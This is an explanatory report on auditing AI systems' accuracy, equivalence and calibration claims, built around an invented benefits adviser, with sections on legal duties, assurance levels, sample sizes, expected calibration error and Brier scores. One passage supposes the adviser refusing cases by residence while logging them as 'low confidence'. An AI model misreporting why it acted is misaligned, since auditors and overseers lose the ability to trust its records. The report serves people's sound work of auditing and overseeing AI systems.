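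Pieces probably had enough summaries to draw on. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* mentions that the company recently announced more than 5.4 million summaries. At a rate of exactly 1 in 100,000, about 54 of those would contain a severe hallucination. But the summaries would be hard to check. If a clinician needed five minutes to compare each one with the patient's record, 300,000 summaries would take 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work for one person.

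The calculation also assumes that reviewers catch every error. If they missed half, 300,000 summaries with no errors found would support only a claim of fewer than 1 error in 50,000. Even a product with half the advertised error rate, or 1 in 200,000, would have only about a 22% chance of producing 300,000 summaries without an error. A company with a modest budget for checking would do better to make a weaker claim. For example, 3,000 summaries without an error would support a claim of fewer than 1 in 1,000.

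The advertised figure also leaves open what counts as "severe" and whether the 100,000 are summaries, sentences or patients. If they are sentences, and each summary has 20, a test of 300,000 sentences would need only 15,000 summaries. That test would be far easier, but it would support a far weaker claim about each patient, and errors within one summary may not be independent.

In *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation*, Rangel (2024) reports that Pieces agreed to clearly disclose its metrics and any known or reasonably knowable harms and misuses. The company also agreed not to make unsubstantiated claims about accuracy or misrepresent how it measures accuracy. Texas brought the case under its general law against deceptive trade practices, so an operator may have to justify an accuracy claim even where no AI law requires it to.

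### Claims that two models are equivalent

Pieces gave a number, but many developers claim only that a new version of a model is as good as the old one. The invented office might hear this from the company that rents it the language model. A common reason for a new version is compression, which stores the model's numbers less precisely so that the model can run on cheaper hardware. Developers often call the loss in quality "negligible".

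Singh audited 17 such claims from three fixed groups of sources: research papers on compression methods, official documentation for compressed models, and documentation from companies that supply software for running them. Singh fixed a list of trigger phrases in advance and included every claim that matched. One claim later dropped out because its recorded quotation did not appear in the source.

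Eleven of the remaining 16 gave enough data for a numerical assessment. Four lacked something basic, such as the number of test questions or the original model's score, or showed their main evidence only in a chart without readable numbers. The last used a graded score for image captions, which Singh's method could not handle because it was designed for answers that are either right or wrong.

None of the 16 stated in advance how large a difference would still count as equivalent. Ten gave no number with the claim, and six cited a result the developer measured afterwards. None released its answers to the individual questions in the tests behind the claim, so no outsider could repeat the comparison.

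The sample sizes may have been better than these omissions suggest. Singh applied a tolerance of two percentage points and found that ten of the 11 assessable claims had used enough test questions. The other had used 1,838, and Singh estimated that it needed 2,010, but that estimate depended on a figure the source had not reported. Singh's formula is meant to give an 80% chance of confirming equivalence, but the sample sizes it requires are more than a quarter too low for that, so some of the ten may also have fallen short. Singh does not call any of the claims false. The paper is a single-author preprint, no second person checked how the sources were classified, and 16 sources are too few to describe the whole field.

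Singh's difficulties are a good reason to set the tolerance first. At one stage Singh used each source's largest reported difference as its tolerance, which raised the number of claims with too few test questions from one to five. Singh later withdrew this reading because nobody had adopted those measured differences as a standard beforehand, and the final count was one.

A model's answers can also change a lot while its accuracy stays the same. Singh examined 1,707 public comparisons between a compressed model and its original on a particular task. In 145 of them, the two models had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. If an update did this to the benefits adviser, its accuracy could stay at 90% while a different set of applicants received the wrong recommendations.

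### What each depth of access can establish

Once a claim is precise, the auditor can list the evidence needed to test it. Evidence can come from using the system as caseworkers do, by entering made-up applicants through their screen. It can also come from the operator's records, which include logs, case files and past settings, or from examining the running software and, if the developer permits, the model.

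| Claim | Access | Can establish | Cannot establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Ordinary use | How often the adviser is right on test cases at 90% confidence | How often it is right on real applicants |
| Calibration | Operator's records | The share right among real recommendations, once specialists have reviewed them; which cases the office left out | Whether the office deleted or altered records beforehand |
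| Calibration | Inside inspection | How the software produces the confidence figure, and whether the screen shows it unchanged | Whether the figure is accurate, which requires correct outcomes |
| Citation | Ordinary use | Whether the cited rule exists and supports the advice | Whether the rule influenced the advice |
| Citation | Operator's records | Which rules the software gave the model for a real case, if it logged them | Whether the model used them |
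| Citation | Inside inspection | Whether changing the rule in a test copy changes the advice | Everything else that influenced the advice |
| Abstention | Ordinary use | Which test applicants receive the low-confidence message | The confidence and threshold behind the message |
| Abstention | Operator's records | The logged confidence, threshold and cause for each real case | Whether the software logged the true cause |
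| Abstention | Inside inspection | Every rule that can trigger the message at present | Which rules were active last month, unless a change history survives |

An auditor with deeper access still needs the shallower kinds. An engineer who read all of the adviser's code would still not know whether its recommendations were right, and the threshold in today's settings may not be the one that applied in November. The office's records are more useful for testing the calibration claim than anything inside the model. Testing the abstention claim requires both the records and access to the model's internals, because if the adviser refused cases based on residence but logged the refusals as "low confidence", the records would look compliant.

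### Evidence that the law already requires

Some of this evidence may exist because the law requires it. Under the European Union's AI Act, AI systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits are high-risk. Article 15 requires the instructions for such a system to state its accuracy and the metrics used. Article 12 requires the system to be able to record events automatically, and Articles 19 and 26 require its provider and the organisation using it to keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

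These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law, covered in the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems, including benefits systems, and to 2 August 2028 for others.

If the invented office were in the EU, these duties would only partly help its auditor. A declared accuracy of 90% describes all recommendations together, so it would not show whether those made with 90% confidence were right 90% of the time. If the office kept logs for only the minimum period, an auditor who arrived in September could find no logs from January.

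Since the end of 2024, American health regulators have required developers of certified health-record software to supply "source attributes" for the predictive tools that come with it, including those that use AI. Source attributes are facts about a tool, such as how its developer built and tested it. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) notes that the regulator also called these rules "AI model card" requirements.

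The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology, which runs the certification programme, published a final rule on 28 October 2026 that removes the requirement. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that the agency had proposed to abolish 34 of its 60 certification criteria but abolished 14. The agency kept the decision-support criterion but removed all its source attributes and the risk-management duties for predictive tools. The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, except for some provisions that follow on 1 January 2027.

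Developers may still owe hospitals similar information under customer contracts, anti-discrimination law or Food and Drug Administration requirements, all of which National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* advises them to check. A hospital that wants to audit a predictive tool should therefore use the purchase contract to require the information it needs, because it can no longer count on the certification programme to supply it.

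### Assurance levels

Two auditors may report the same finding after seeing very different evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this difference. They designed the levels for frontier AI companies and judged their feasibility in January 2026.

| Level | Typical work | What the auditor takes on trust | Feasibility, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
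| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; tests of one system and a few internal documents | Most of what the company states | Already achievable |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; internal records, samples of logs, interviews across the company | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Years; full access and continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Uncertain; possibly early 2027 |
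| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | That nobody has found a wholly new way to cheat or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography | Uncertain; possibly late 2027 |

AAL-1 is therefore the only level that the paper treats as established practice. The date it forecast for AAL-2 has passed, but that does not show that anyone has completed such an audit. Its forecasts for the two highest levels were based on the assumption that significant investment would begin soon. The paper's cost estimates, which are very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, about $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million a year for the levels above. Auditing a single benefits adviser would presumably cost much less than auditing a frontier company.

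An auditor can be very sure that a company's safeguards are poor, so a high level does not mean a good result. The level also differs from statistical confidence. If the invented office picked 300 abstentions for the auditor to check and all were clean, the calculated upper bound would still be 1%, but it would be weak evidence about the abstentions the office did not pick. A report should therefore state both the bound and who chose the sample.

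An auditor with only a test login and the office's own summary of its logs would be working at roughly AAL-1. To approach AAL-2, the auditor would draw the sample from the full logs, interview caseworkers and confirm that the test system matched the one they use. Neither level of audit would reliably detect logs that the office had rewritten before the auditor arrived, so AAL-4 calls for tamper-evident records.

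### When a finding expires

Brundage and colleagues propose "live certification" so that findings expire when a system changes. Each certificate lists the changes that would require another review, and when one occurs, the certifier flags or downgrades the certificate until someone has reviewed it. A fixed expiry date is a simpler alternative. They would also check more often what changes faster, with a yearly or half-yearly review of how a company makes decisions, a fresh review after a major release or incident, and automated monitoring of settings and behaviour that can change at any time.

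They acknowledge that the field has not agreed how large a change should trigger recertification. For the invented adviser, an auditor can at least use the three claims to decide what to recheck. A new model or system prompt would put all three findings in doubt. A revised benefits rule would affect the citation finding and probably the calibration finding, while a new threshold or routing rule would affect the abstention finding. The calibration finding could also go out of date without a software change, for instance if a factory closed and the office received many applications of a kind it had rarely seen.

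Expiry need not mean repeating the whole audit. After an update, the auditor could run the same cases through the old and new versions and test whether their accuracy differs by less than an agreed tolerance. With one constant corrected, Singh's formula for the number of cases required is:

*n* = ((1.645 + 1.282) × √*d* ÷ *m*)²

Here *m* is the tolerance and *d* is the share of cases that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. The figure 1.645 limits the chance of wrongly declaring the versions equivalent to 5%, and 1.282 gives an 80% chance of confirming equivalence if their true accuracy is identical. Singh uses 0.842 instead of 1.282, which lowers that 80% chance to about 60%. The value 0.842 is right for ruling out a difference in one direction, but this test has to rule out differences in both. With *d* at 14%, which was typical of compressed models on a widely used general-knowledge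 test, a tolerance of two percentage points requires about 3,000 cases. Halving the tolerance to one point quadruples that to about 12,000. Both figures are minimums, because any real difference between the versions would make equivalence harder to confirm.

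## Testing a calibration claim from outside

An auditor can test the invented benefits office's 90% claim without seeing inside the model, in six steps:

1. Draw a sample of cases by a rule chosen in advance.
2. Record the adviser's confidence in each case before anyone knows whether the recommendation is right.
3. Ask specialists who have not seen the recommendation to establish the correct answer.
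4. Group the cases by stated confidence.
5. Compare each group's average confidence with the share of its recommendations that were right.
6. Report how much of the difference could be due to chance.

Anyone can repeat the arithmetic of grouping, comparing and reporting. Mistakes in choosing cases, recording confidence or deciding what was correct are harder to spot because they don't show in the final percentage.

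### Test applications or real ones

An auditor who writes test applications can work out the correct answers beforehand and be sure that the office did not pick the cases, but the result will depend on how difficult the applications are. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports a pre-registered study of 11 models, which were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists had already found this "hard-easy effect" in people. In one task, a model was given a person's sex and an age the person had reached, guessed their age at death, and stated the probability that the guess was within a given number of years of the truth. Official life tables supplied the real probability. When the guess had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the real probability was 9.6%.

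Suppose the invented adviser always states 90% confidence, and is right on 95% of simple applications and 75% of complicated ones. If three-quarters of real applications are simple, the adviser is right 90% of the time and the office's claim is true. An auditor who tested it on equal numbers of simple and complicated applications would measure 85%. The auditor could correct for this by weighting the results to match the real mix, but would have to get the mix from the office.

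Cases drawn from the logs already have the right mix. The auditor should draw them at random from the full log, but may restrict the draw to recommendations in the agreed range of 88% to 92% confidence, because the adviser stated those figures before anyone knew the outcome. Leaving out cases because of something learned afterwards would bias the result. Using the logs also saves work. If one recommendation in five falls within the range, an auditor who wrote test applications instead would need about 2,000 to get 400 usable ones, since nobody can predict what confidence the adviser will state.

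The sample must also exclude cases that the office used to adjust its confidence figures. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) describes one such adjustment, histogram binning, which replaces a model's raw figure with the share of past recommendations in the same range that were right. If recommendations with raw figures near 95% were right 90% of the time last year, the adviser would now display 90% for that range. A test on last year's cases would then show perfect calibration, however accurate the adviser was on new ones.

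An auditor with access to the logs should probably base the main result on them and use test applications to check the logs. Re-entering a few dozen logged applications through the caseworker's screen would show whether the adviser still gives roughly the confidence figures on record. Some variation is normal, since a language model can answer the same question differently each time, but a consistent difference would mean that the system or the log had changed.

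### How a language model's confidence becomes a number

The simplest way for an operator to get a confidence figure from a language model is to ask for one. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ended each test question with a request for a whole number from 0 to 100, explaining that 50 meant a coin flip. The model generates this number as text, so it can change with the wording of the request. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) compares requests that use different scales (0 to 1, 0 to 10, or a percentage) or ask for "confidence" instead of "probability", and finds that stated confidence is not very robust. With small models, stated confidence may be almost useless. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes models of 3 to 9 billion parameters that report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

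Some systems express confidence in words such as "likely" or "I am not very sure". *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) lists three ways to convert these into numbers: people assign a value to each expression, researchers fit values to a small set of cases with known answers, or a second language model interprets the expression in context. The paper also warns that cautious wording may reflect a style the model has learned and have little to do with how much it knows. If the invented adviser used words, the office and its auditor would need to agree on a number for each word before the test, because no result could contradict "likely" without one.

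Operators can also use the probabilities that a model computes as it writes. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculate a probability for every possible next token. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) takes the geometric mean of the probabilities of an answer's tokens. For three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, this is the cube root of 0.36, or about 0.71. In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026), researchers instead showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and recorded the probability of "true". Many companies that rent out models do not reveal token probabilities, so an operator such as the benefits office may be unable to use either method.

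A fourth method is to ask the same question repeatedly and count how often the answers agree. If eight runs out of ten return "eligible", the confidence is 80%.

These methods can disagree because they measure different things. Suppose the adviser misreads a rule about savings. If all ten runs repeat the mistake, agreement is 100%. The model's stated confidence might be only 85% because it was trained to sound cautious, and the token probability might be 60% because the model could have worded the same answer in several ways.

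Even a single method can give very different figures for the same answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) measured the token probability of answers from five small open models on four sets of questions, varying the text that came before each answer. The average token confidence was 14.9% after the bare question and 73.2% after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, this change reversed the result on whether stated or token confidence was better calibrated. Kim and Kang conclude that no prompt is a neutral baseline, and that an operator should set any threshold under the prompt it uses.

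For the benefits adviser, the auditor should therefore test the figure that the office's own prompt produces on the caseworker's screen. A calibration result that the model's developer obtained with another prompt or method would apply to a different figure. The office should also tell the auditor if it changes how it obtains the figure, since "90%" might then mean something else.

The timing of the figure matters too. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked an OpenAI model, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, to choose 100 open problems in geometry and give its probability of solving each. Eight turned out to have solutions already, two of which the model had found while drawing up the list, and the researchers left all eight out of their main analysis. The benefits office could create a similar problem if it filled gaps in its logs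 by running the adviser again on old applications, because the guidance the adviser consults might by then include lessons from those cases.

### Establishing the correct answers

The specialists who decide the correct answers will make mistakes too. Suppose the adviser is right in exactly 90% of cases, and the specialists' final answer is wrong in 5%, regardless of whether the adviser was right. The specialists would then agree with the adviser in 95% of the cases it got right and 5% of those it got wrong:

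0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86

If the adviser's claim of 90% accuracy were true but the specialists checking it were wrong in 5% of cases, independently of the adviser, the measured accuracy would be 86%, below the agreed range of 87% to 93%. If the specialists were wrong in 7.5% of cases, it would be 84%. To estimate this error, the auditor could have a separate panel decide some of the applications again. Errors that the specialists share with the adviser are harder to detect. If both relied on the same misleading guidance note, the specialists would mark the adviser's mistakes as correct, and the measured accuracy would be too high.

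The marking rule also affects measured accuracy, as it did for the maths answers that Singh rescored. When Kim and Kang required an exact match with the reference answer instead of a partial one, measured accuracy fell by 10.6 percentage points on average. Answers of "eligible" or "not eligible" are less open to differences in marking, but the office and its auditor would still need a rule for an applicant who qualifies for a smaller payment than the adviser implied.

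### Comparing 84% with 90%

Suppose the auditor draws 400 recommendations at 90% confidence and the specialists find that 336 were right, which is 84%. Even if the claim were true, chance would move the result somewhat above or below 90%. The standard error measures the typical size of this movement:

√(0.90 × 0.10 ÷ 400) = 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points

The result is six points, or four standard errors, below the claim. A calibrated adviser would score this low in far fewer than one audit in a thousand.

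If the auditor had checked only 50 recommendations and found 42 right, the share would also be 84%. But the standard error would be 4.2 points, putting the result only 1.4 standard errors below the claim. A calibrated adviser would get 42 or fewer right in about one audit in eight, so this result would not show whether the claim is true.

For the 400 cases, a 95% confidence interval calculated by Wilson's method runs from 80.1% to 87.3%. (If auditors repeated the audit many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true rate.) The interval excludes 90%, so the adviser is overconfident at that level. However, it just includes 87%, the lowest rate that both sides agreed to accept. A one-sided test, which checks only whether the true rate is below 87%, would put the adviser outside the tolerance at the usual 5% error level. Both methods are respectable, so the auditor should choose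 one when setting the tolerance.

### How many cases an auditor needs

The auditor can calculate the sample size before starting. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 84%, the number of cases is:

*n* = ((1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.842 × √(0.84 × 0.16)) ÷ (0.90 − 0.84))² ≈ 223

Using 1.96 limits the chance of rejecting a true claim to 5%, and using 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall. Detecting smaller errors takes many more cases. A fall to 87% would take about 840.

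Confirming a claim also takes many cases. If 50 cases fail to show that the adviser is overconfident, that does not prove it is calibrated. If the adviser is in fact right 90% of the time, an auditor would need about 860 cases to have an 80% chance of establishing that its true rate lies between 87% and 93%. An office that wants to advertise a successful audit should therefore expect to need a larger sample than a critic would need to expose a serious error.

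Medical statisticians have studied this problem for years, because hospitals need to know whether a model that predicts patients' outcomes works on patients who weren't used to develop it. They call such a test an external validation. *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models* (Pavlou, Qu and colleagues, 2021) gives formulas for how many cases are needed to measure performance precisely or to detect a difference from a target value. An auditor who only wanted to report the adviser's accuracy to within three percentage points either way would need about 384 cases if the true rate were 90%.

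Many published validations are too small to assess calibration reliably. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* shows this with 100 simulated studies of a model for covid-19 patients, each with 100 participants. The simulation assumed the model was perfectly calibrated, yet the 100 calibration curves scattered around the line of perfect calibration.

A common rule of thumb is to include at least 100 people who had the predicted outcome and 100 who did not. For the benefits adviser, that means 100 right and 100 wrong recommendations, which would take about 1,000 cases at 90% accuracy. *External validation of clinical prediction models* finds that even 200 of each can be too few to assess calibration, and recommends simulating the planned study to see how precise its estimates would be.

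In a worked example for another medical model, *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (2025) calculates a required sample of 1,056 patients with an established method and 1,181 with a Bayesian one, which represents existing knowledge of the model's performance as probabilities. In both calculations, estimating the calibration slope required the most patients. The slope shows whether a model's high predictions are too high and its low ones too low, so estimating it requires cases across the whole range. The benefits office's claim concerns only one confidence level, so a few hundred cases can refute it.

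All these calculations for the adviser assume that the cases are independent. One misread rule could produce a cluster of errors, and then 400 cases would contain less information than the formula assumes. The auditor can reduce the problem by spreading the sample over all three months of the audit period and counting each household once. If many of the errors still have the same cause, the auditor should report that and give a wider interval.

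### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

An operator may claim that its confidence figures are accurate at every level. To test this, auditors often draw a reliability diagram, which plots stated confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of right answers on the vertical axis. Perfect calibration lies along the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence. Each point should have its own confidence interval. Even for a perfectly calibrated system, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of ten 95% intervals will miss the diagonal, so a single stray point is weak evidence of miscalibration.

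Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. The auditor sorts *N* cases into groups of similar confidence, called bins, and calculates:

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ ÷ *N*) × |confᵦ − accᵦ|

Here *n*ᵦ is the number of cases in bin *b*, confᵦ is their average stated confidence and accᵦ is the share that were right. The vertical bars mean that a gap counts the same whether confidence is above or below accuracy.

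The results of Khaitan and colleagues make a good worked example. After removing the eight problems that already had solutions and five whose wording was defective, they had 87 left:

| Stated chance of solving | Problems | Average stated | Solved | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (4.8%) | 0.23 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5.3%) | 0.12 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (17.6%) | 0.11 |
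| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (37.5%) | 0.04 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 | 0.01 |
| All | 87 | 61.7% | 9 (10.3%) | 0.51 |

The 42 problems in the lowest band, for example, are 48% of the total and have a gap of 47.7 points, so they contribute 0.48 × 0.477, or 0.23, to the ECE. The researchers also published the result without exclusions, which was 13 solved out of 100 and an ECE of 0.49, so readers can see that the finding does not depend on the exclusions. The invented office should also publish both figures whenever it leaves cases out.

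### Why a calibrated system has an ECE above zero

In a bin of 40 cases, the share of right answers will almost never equal the average confidence exactly, even if the system is perfectly calibrated. Expected calibration error (ECE) counts only the size of each gap, so chance gaps in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling out.

Suppose an adviser makes 400 recommendations, all with confidence close to 80%, and is right 80% of the time at every confidence level. An auditor sorts them by confidence into ten bins of 40. The standard error of the accuracy in each bin is √(0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 40), or 0.063. The average chance gap between a bin's accuracy and its confidence is about 0.8 times the standard error, so the measured expected calibration error (ECE) will be near 0.05, although the true error is zero. With a single bin of 400, it would be near 0.016. An operator could therefore lower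 its published ECE by using fewer bins, without improving the adviser.

The easiest remedy is to work out what ECE a perfectly calibrated system would get. In the ten-bin example, it would exceed about 0.07 in roughly one audit in twenty. A measured ECE of 0.12 would therefore be good evidence of miscalibration, but 0.06 would not.

Kumar and colleagues recommend an estimator from weather forecasting that subtracts the expected effect of chance. It uses the squared gap in each bin and deducts:

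accᵦ × (1 − accᵦ) ÷ (*n*ᵦ − 1)

In the example, the average squared gap due to chance is 0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 40, or 0.004. The deduction also averages 0.004, so the corrected estimate averages zero, as it should. Kumar and colleagues prove that the number of cases needed grows with the square root of the number of bins under this method, and in proportion to the number of bins without the correction. They also offer a correction for ECE itself that estimates the effect of chance by simulation, but they present it as a practical approximation, without a proof.

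Bins can also hide errors. Suppose the adviser is right 91% of the time when it states 81% confidence, and 79% of the time when it states 89%. If the two groups are the same size and fall into the same bin, average confidence and accuracy are both 85%, so the bin shows no gap even though each stated confidence is off by ten points. Kumar and colleagues found this effect in an image-recognition model. Its calibration error appeared to be about 0.02 with the usual 15 bins, but finer bins showed an error at least twice as large.

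An auditor therefore has reasons to use both few bins and many. *T-Cal* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with a test that tries several bin widths. For each width, the test calculates a corrected error and compares it with the error chance would produce in a perfectly calibrated model. If the error is too large at any width, the test rejects the claim of calibration.

Lee and colleagues also prove that no test can succeed in every case. If a model's accuracy could vary arbitrarily between very close confidence levels, such as 90.01% and 90.02%, no finite sample would reveal the errors. The benefits adviser avoids this problem if it displays only whole percentages, because the auditor can check each displayed value separately, given enough cases.

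### Measurements on recent models

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Across all question sets, the models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but only 79% of their answers were correct. On the life-expectancy task, models marketed for reasoning had an average expected calibration error of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for ordinary chat models.

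ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions that they kept private, so that no developer could train on them. They asked each model every question three times. The ECE ranged from 0.067 for GPT-5 at its standard setting to 0.344 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, while a human volunteer scored 0.053. The differences among the best models mean little, because 200 questions in ten bins would give even a perfectly calibrated model an ECE above zero. Flash-Lite's score is too high for chance to explain. It was also worse than the older Gemini 2.5 models, so the benefits office could not assume that a newer model would be at least as well calibrated as the one it replaced.

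The model that Khaitan and colleagues studied had a much larger ECE, 0.51. The task was unusually difficult, and the model had to predict whether it would find a solution at all, whereas the benefits adviser rates an answer it already has. The model also chose its own problems and kept only those it thought it had at least an even chance of solving, which may have favoured problems whose difficulty it underestimated. The result is strong evidence that the model is overconfident on open mathematical problems, but a poor guide to how it would perform on benefits applications.

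Developers' own figures need similar care. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) reports an ECE of 0.0338 for a model that answers "yes", "no" or "to be determined". That figure comes from the validation data, which developers typically consult while adjusting a model. The paper reports accuracy on a separate test set of 44,597 cases, so an auditor would ask for the calibration result on that set too. Chandrasekaran accepts that each new field of use needs its own calibration and validation.

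### The Epic Sepsis Model

Hospitals have long relied on suppliers' predictive models and then had outsiders test them. Epic, an American supplier of electronic medical records, built a model into its software to warn staff about patients at risk of sepsis, a severe response to infection that can damage organs and kill. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that external validations of the first version produced areas under the curve (AUCs) between 0.47 and 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Because the results varied this much, a good result at one hospital was weak evidence that the model would work well at another.

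Epic then released a second version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 227,091 hospital stays at four large American health systems and finds AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. The new version performed better than the first, but its performance still varied greatly between institutions, and staff received many alerts about patients who did not have sepsis. A model with a high AUC can still produce many false alerts when a disease is uncommon. Suppose 5 patients in 100 have sepsis, and a model flags 4 of them along with 14 of the other 95. It separates the two groups fairly well, yet only 4 of its 18 alerts, or 22%, are correct. The study recommends that hospitals validate the model on their own patients.

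None of these AUCs shows whether the model is calibrated. If Epic halved every risk figure, the patients would stay in the same order and the AUC would not change, but a patient with a 30% risk would appear to have a 15% risk. The model in Khaitan and colleagues' study ranked the problems reasonably well, with an AUC of 0.71, but its average confidence was six times its success rate. A hospital could rely on the ranking if it used the sepsis score only to decide whom to examine first, but it would also need a calibration test if it quoted the risk to patients or compared it with the risk of a treatment.

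It is also unclear what counts as one case for the sepsis model, because it issues new predictions throughout a patient's stay. Many validations judge it on each patient's highest score, which is a different test from judging every prediction. Caseworkers at the invented office may enter an application three times as documents arrive, and receive three recommendations with different confidence figures. The auditor could count all three or only the last one before the decision. Counting the last is probably a fairer test of the office's claim, since the caseworker had that recommendation when deciding, but the audit plan should specify which to count.

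## When a system passes a calibration test but its confidence misleads

Suppose an audit finds that exactly 90% of the recommendations that the invented benefits adviser makes with 90% confidence are right. The office's claim is true, but the figure could still mislead caseworkers. If nine applicants in ten are eligible, the adviser could get this result by answering "eligible, 90% confidence" every time without reading the application. Its expected calibration error would be zero, but it would recommend paying every ineligible applicant.

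### The Brier score

To detect this, an auditor has to measure how well the adviser separates eligible from ineligible applicants. The usual measure is the Brier score. The auditor turns each recommendation into a probability that the applicant is eligible, so "eligible" at 90% confidence becomes 0.9 and "not eligible" at 90% becomes 0.1. The Brier score is the average squared difference between these probabilities and the actual outcomes, which are 1 for eligible applicants and 0 for ineligible ones. Lower scores are better.

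If half of all applicants are eligible, an adviser that always states 50% is calibrated. It misses by 0.5 every time and scores 0.25. Another adviser gives half the applicants 90% and the other half 10%, and both figures are calibrated. It misses by 0.1 in nine cases out of ten and by 0.9 in the tenth:

0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09

The score splits into three parts, which *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives step by step. Sort the cases into groups by stated probability. In group *k*, let *p*ₖ be the stated probability, *q*ₖ the share of applicants who were eligible, and *w*ₖ the group's share of all cases. The group's average score is:

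*q*ₖ(*p*ₖ − 1)² + (1 − *q*ₖ)*p*ₖ² = (*p*ₖ − *q*ₖ)² + *q*ₖ(1 − *q*ₖ)

Averaging over the groups, with *ȳ* as the share of all applicants who were eligible, gives:

Brier score = Σ *w*ₖ(*p*ₖ − *q*ₖ)² − Σ *w*ₖ(*q*ₖ − *ȳ*)² + *ȳ*(1 − *ȳ*)

- **Reliability**, Σ *w*ₖ(*p*ₖ − *q*ₖ)², measures miscalibration. Despite its name, lower is better.
- **Resolution**, Σ *w*ₖ(*q*ₖ − *ȳ*)², measures how far the groups differ from the overall rate. Higher is better.
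- **Uncertainty**, *ȳ*(1 − *ȳ*), depends only on the cases. It is the score an adviser would get by stating the overall rate every time.

| Adviser | Share eligible | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always states 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| States 90% or 10%, correctly | 50% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| States 99% or 1% when the true rates are 90% and 10% | 50% | 0.008 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.098 |
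| Always states 90% | 90% | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

A Brier score of 0.09 is good when half the applicants are eligible, but when 90% are, a system could get the same score by giving every applicant a 90% chance. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) therefore uses uncertainty, the score from always forecasting the base rate, as the benchmark. A useful forecaster scores below it, which requires more resolution than miscalibration.

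The overconfident adviser in the table is far more useful than the calibrated one that always states 50%. It is also easy to repair with histogram binning, which would display 90% wherever the adviser states 99%. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) shows that this kind of adjustment gives the best score that the grouping allows. The repair would not help an adviser that always states 50%, because that adviser puts everyone in the same group.

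Calibration still has some value for decisions. Foster and Hart prove that people who act on calibrated forecasts could not have done better in the long run by consistently treating one stated figure as another. But different scoring rules can rank two calibrated forecasters differently, so an auditor comparing two advisers should first choose a rule that reflects how much harm each kind of mistake does.

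For the benefits adviser, the auditor should calculate all three terms on a random sample of recommendations at every confidence level. The report should also give the share of applicants who were eligible and how many ineligible applicants the adviser identified.

### Passing the test without knowledge

An adviser that always stated 90% would fail the calibration test once the share of eligible applicants changed. A forecaster that randomises can avoid this failure, even if it knows nothing about the events. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) proves that such a forecaster can become as closely calibrated as desired in the long run, whatever happens.

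In a game where Nature picks the outcomes and the forecaster picks a method, a forecaster who never randomises can lose. If it rains whenever the forecast chance of rain is below 50% and stays dry otherwise, every forecast will be off by at least 50 percentage points.

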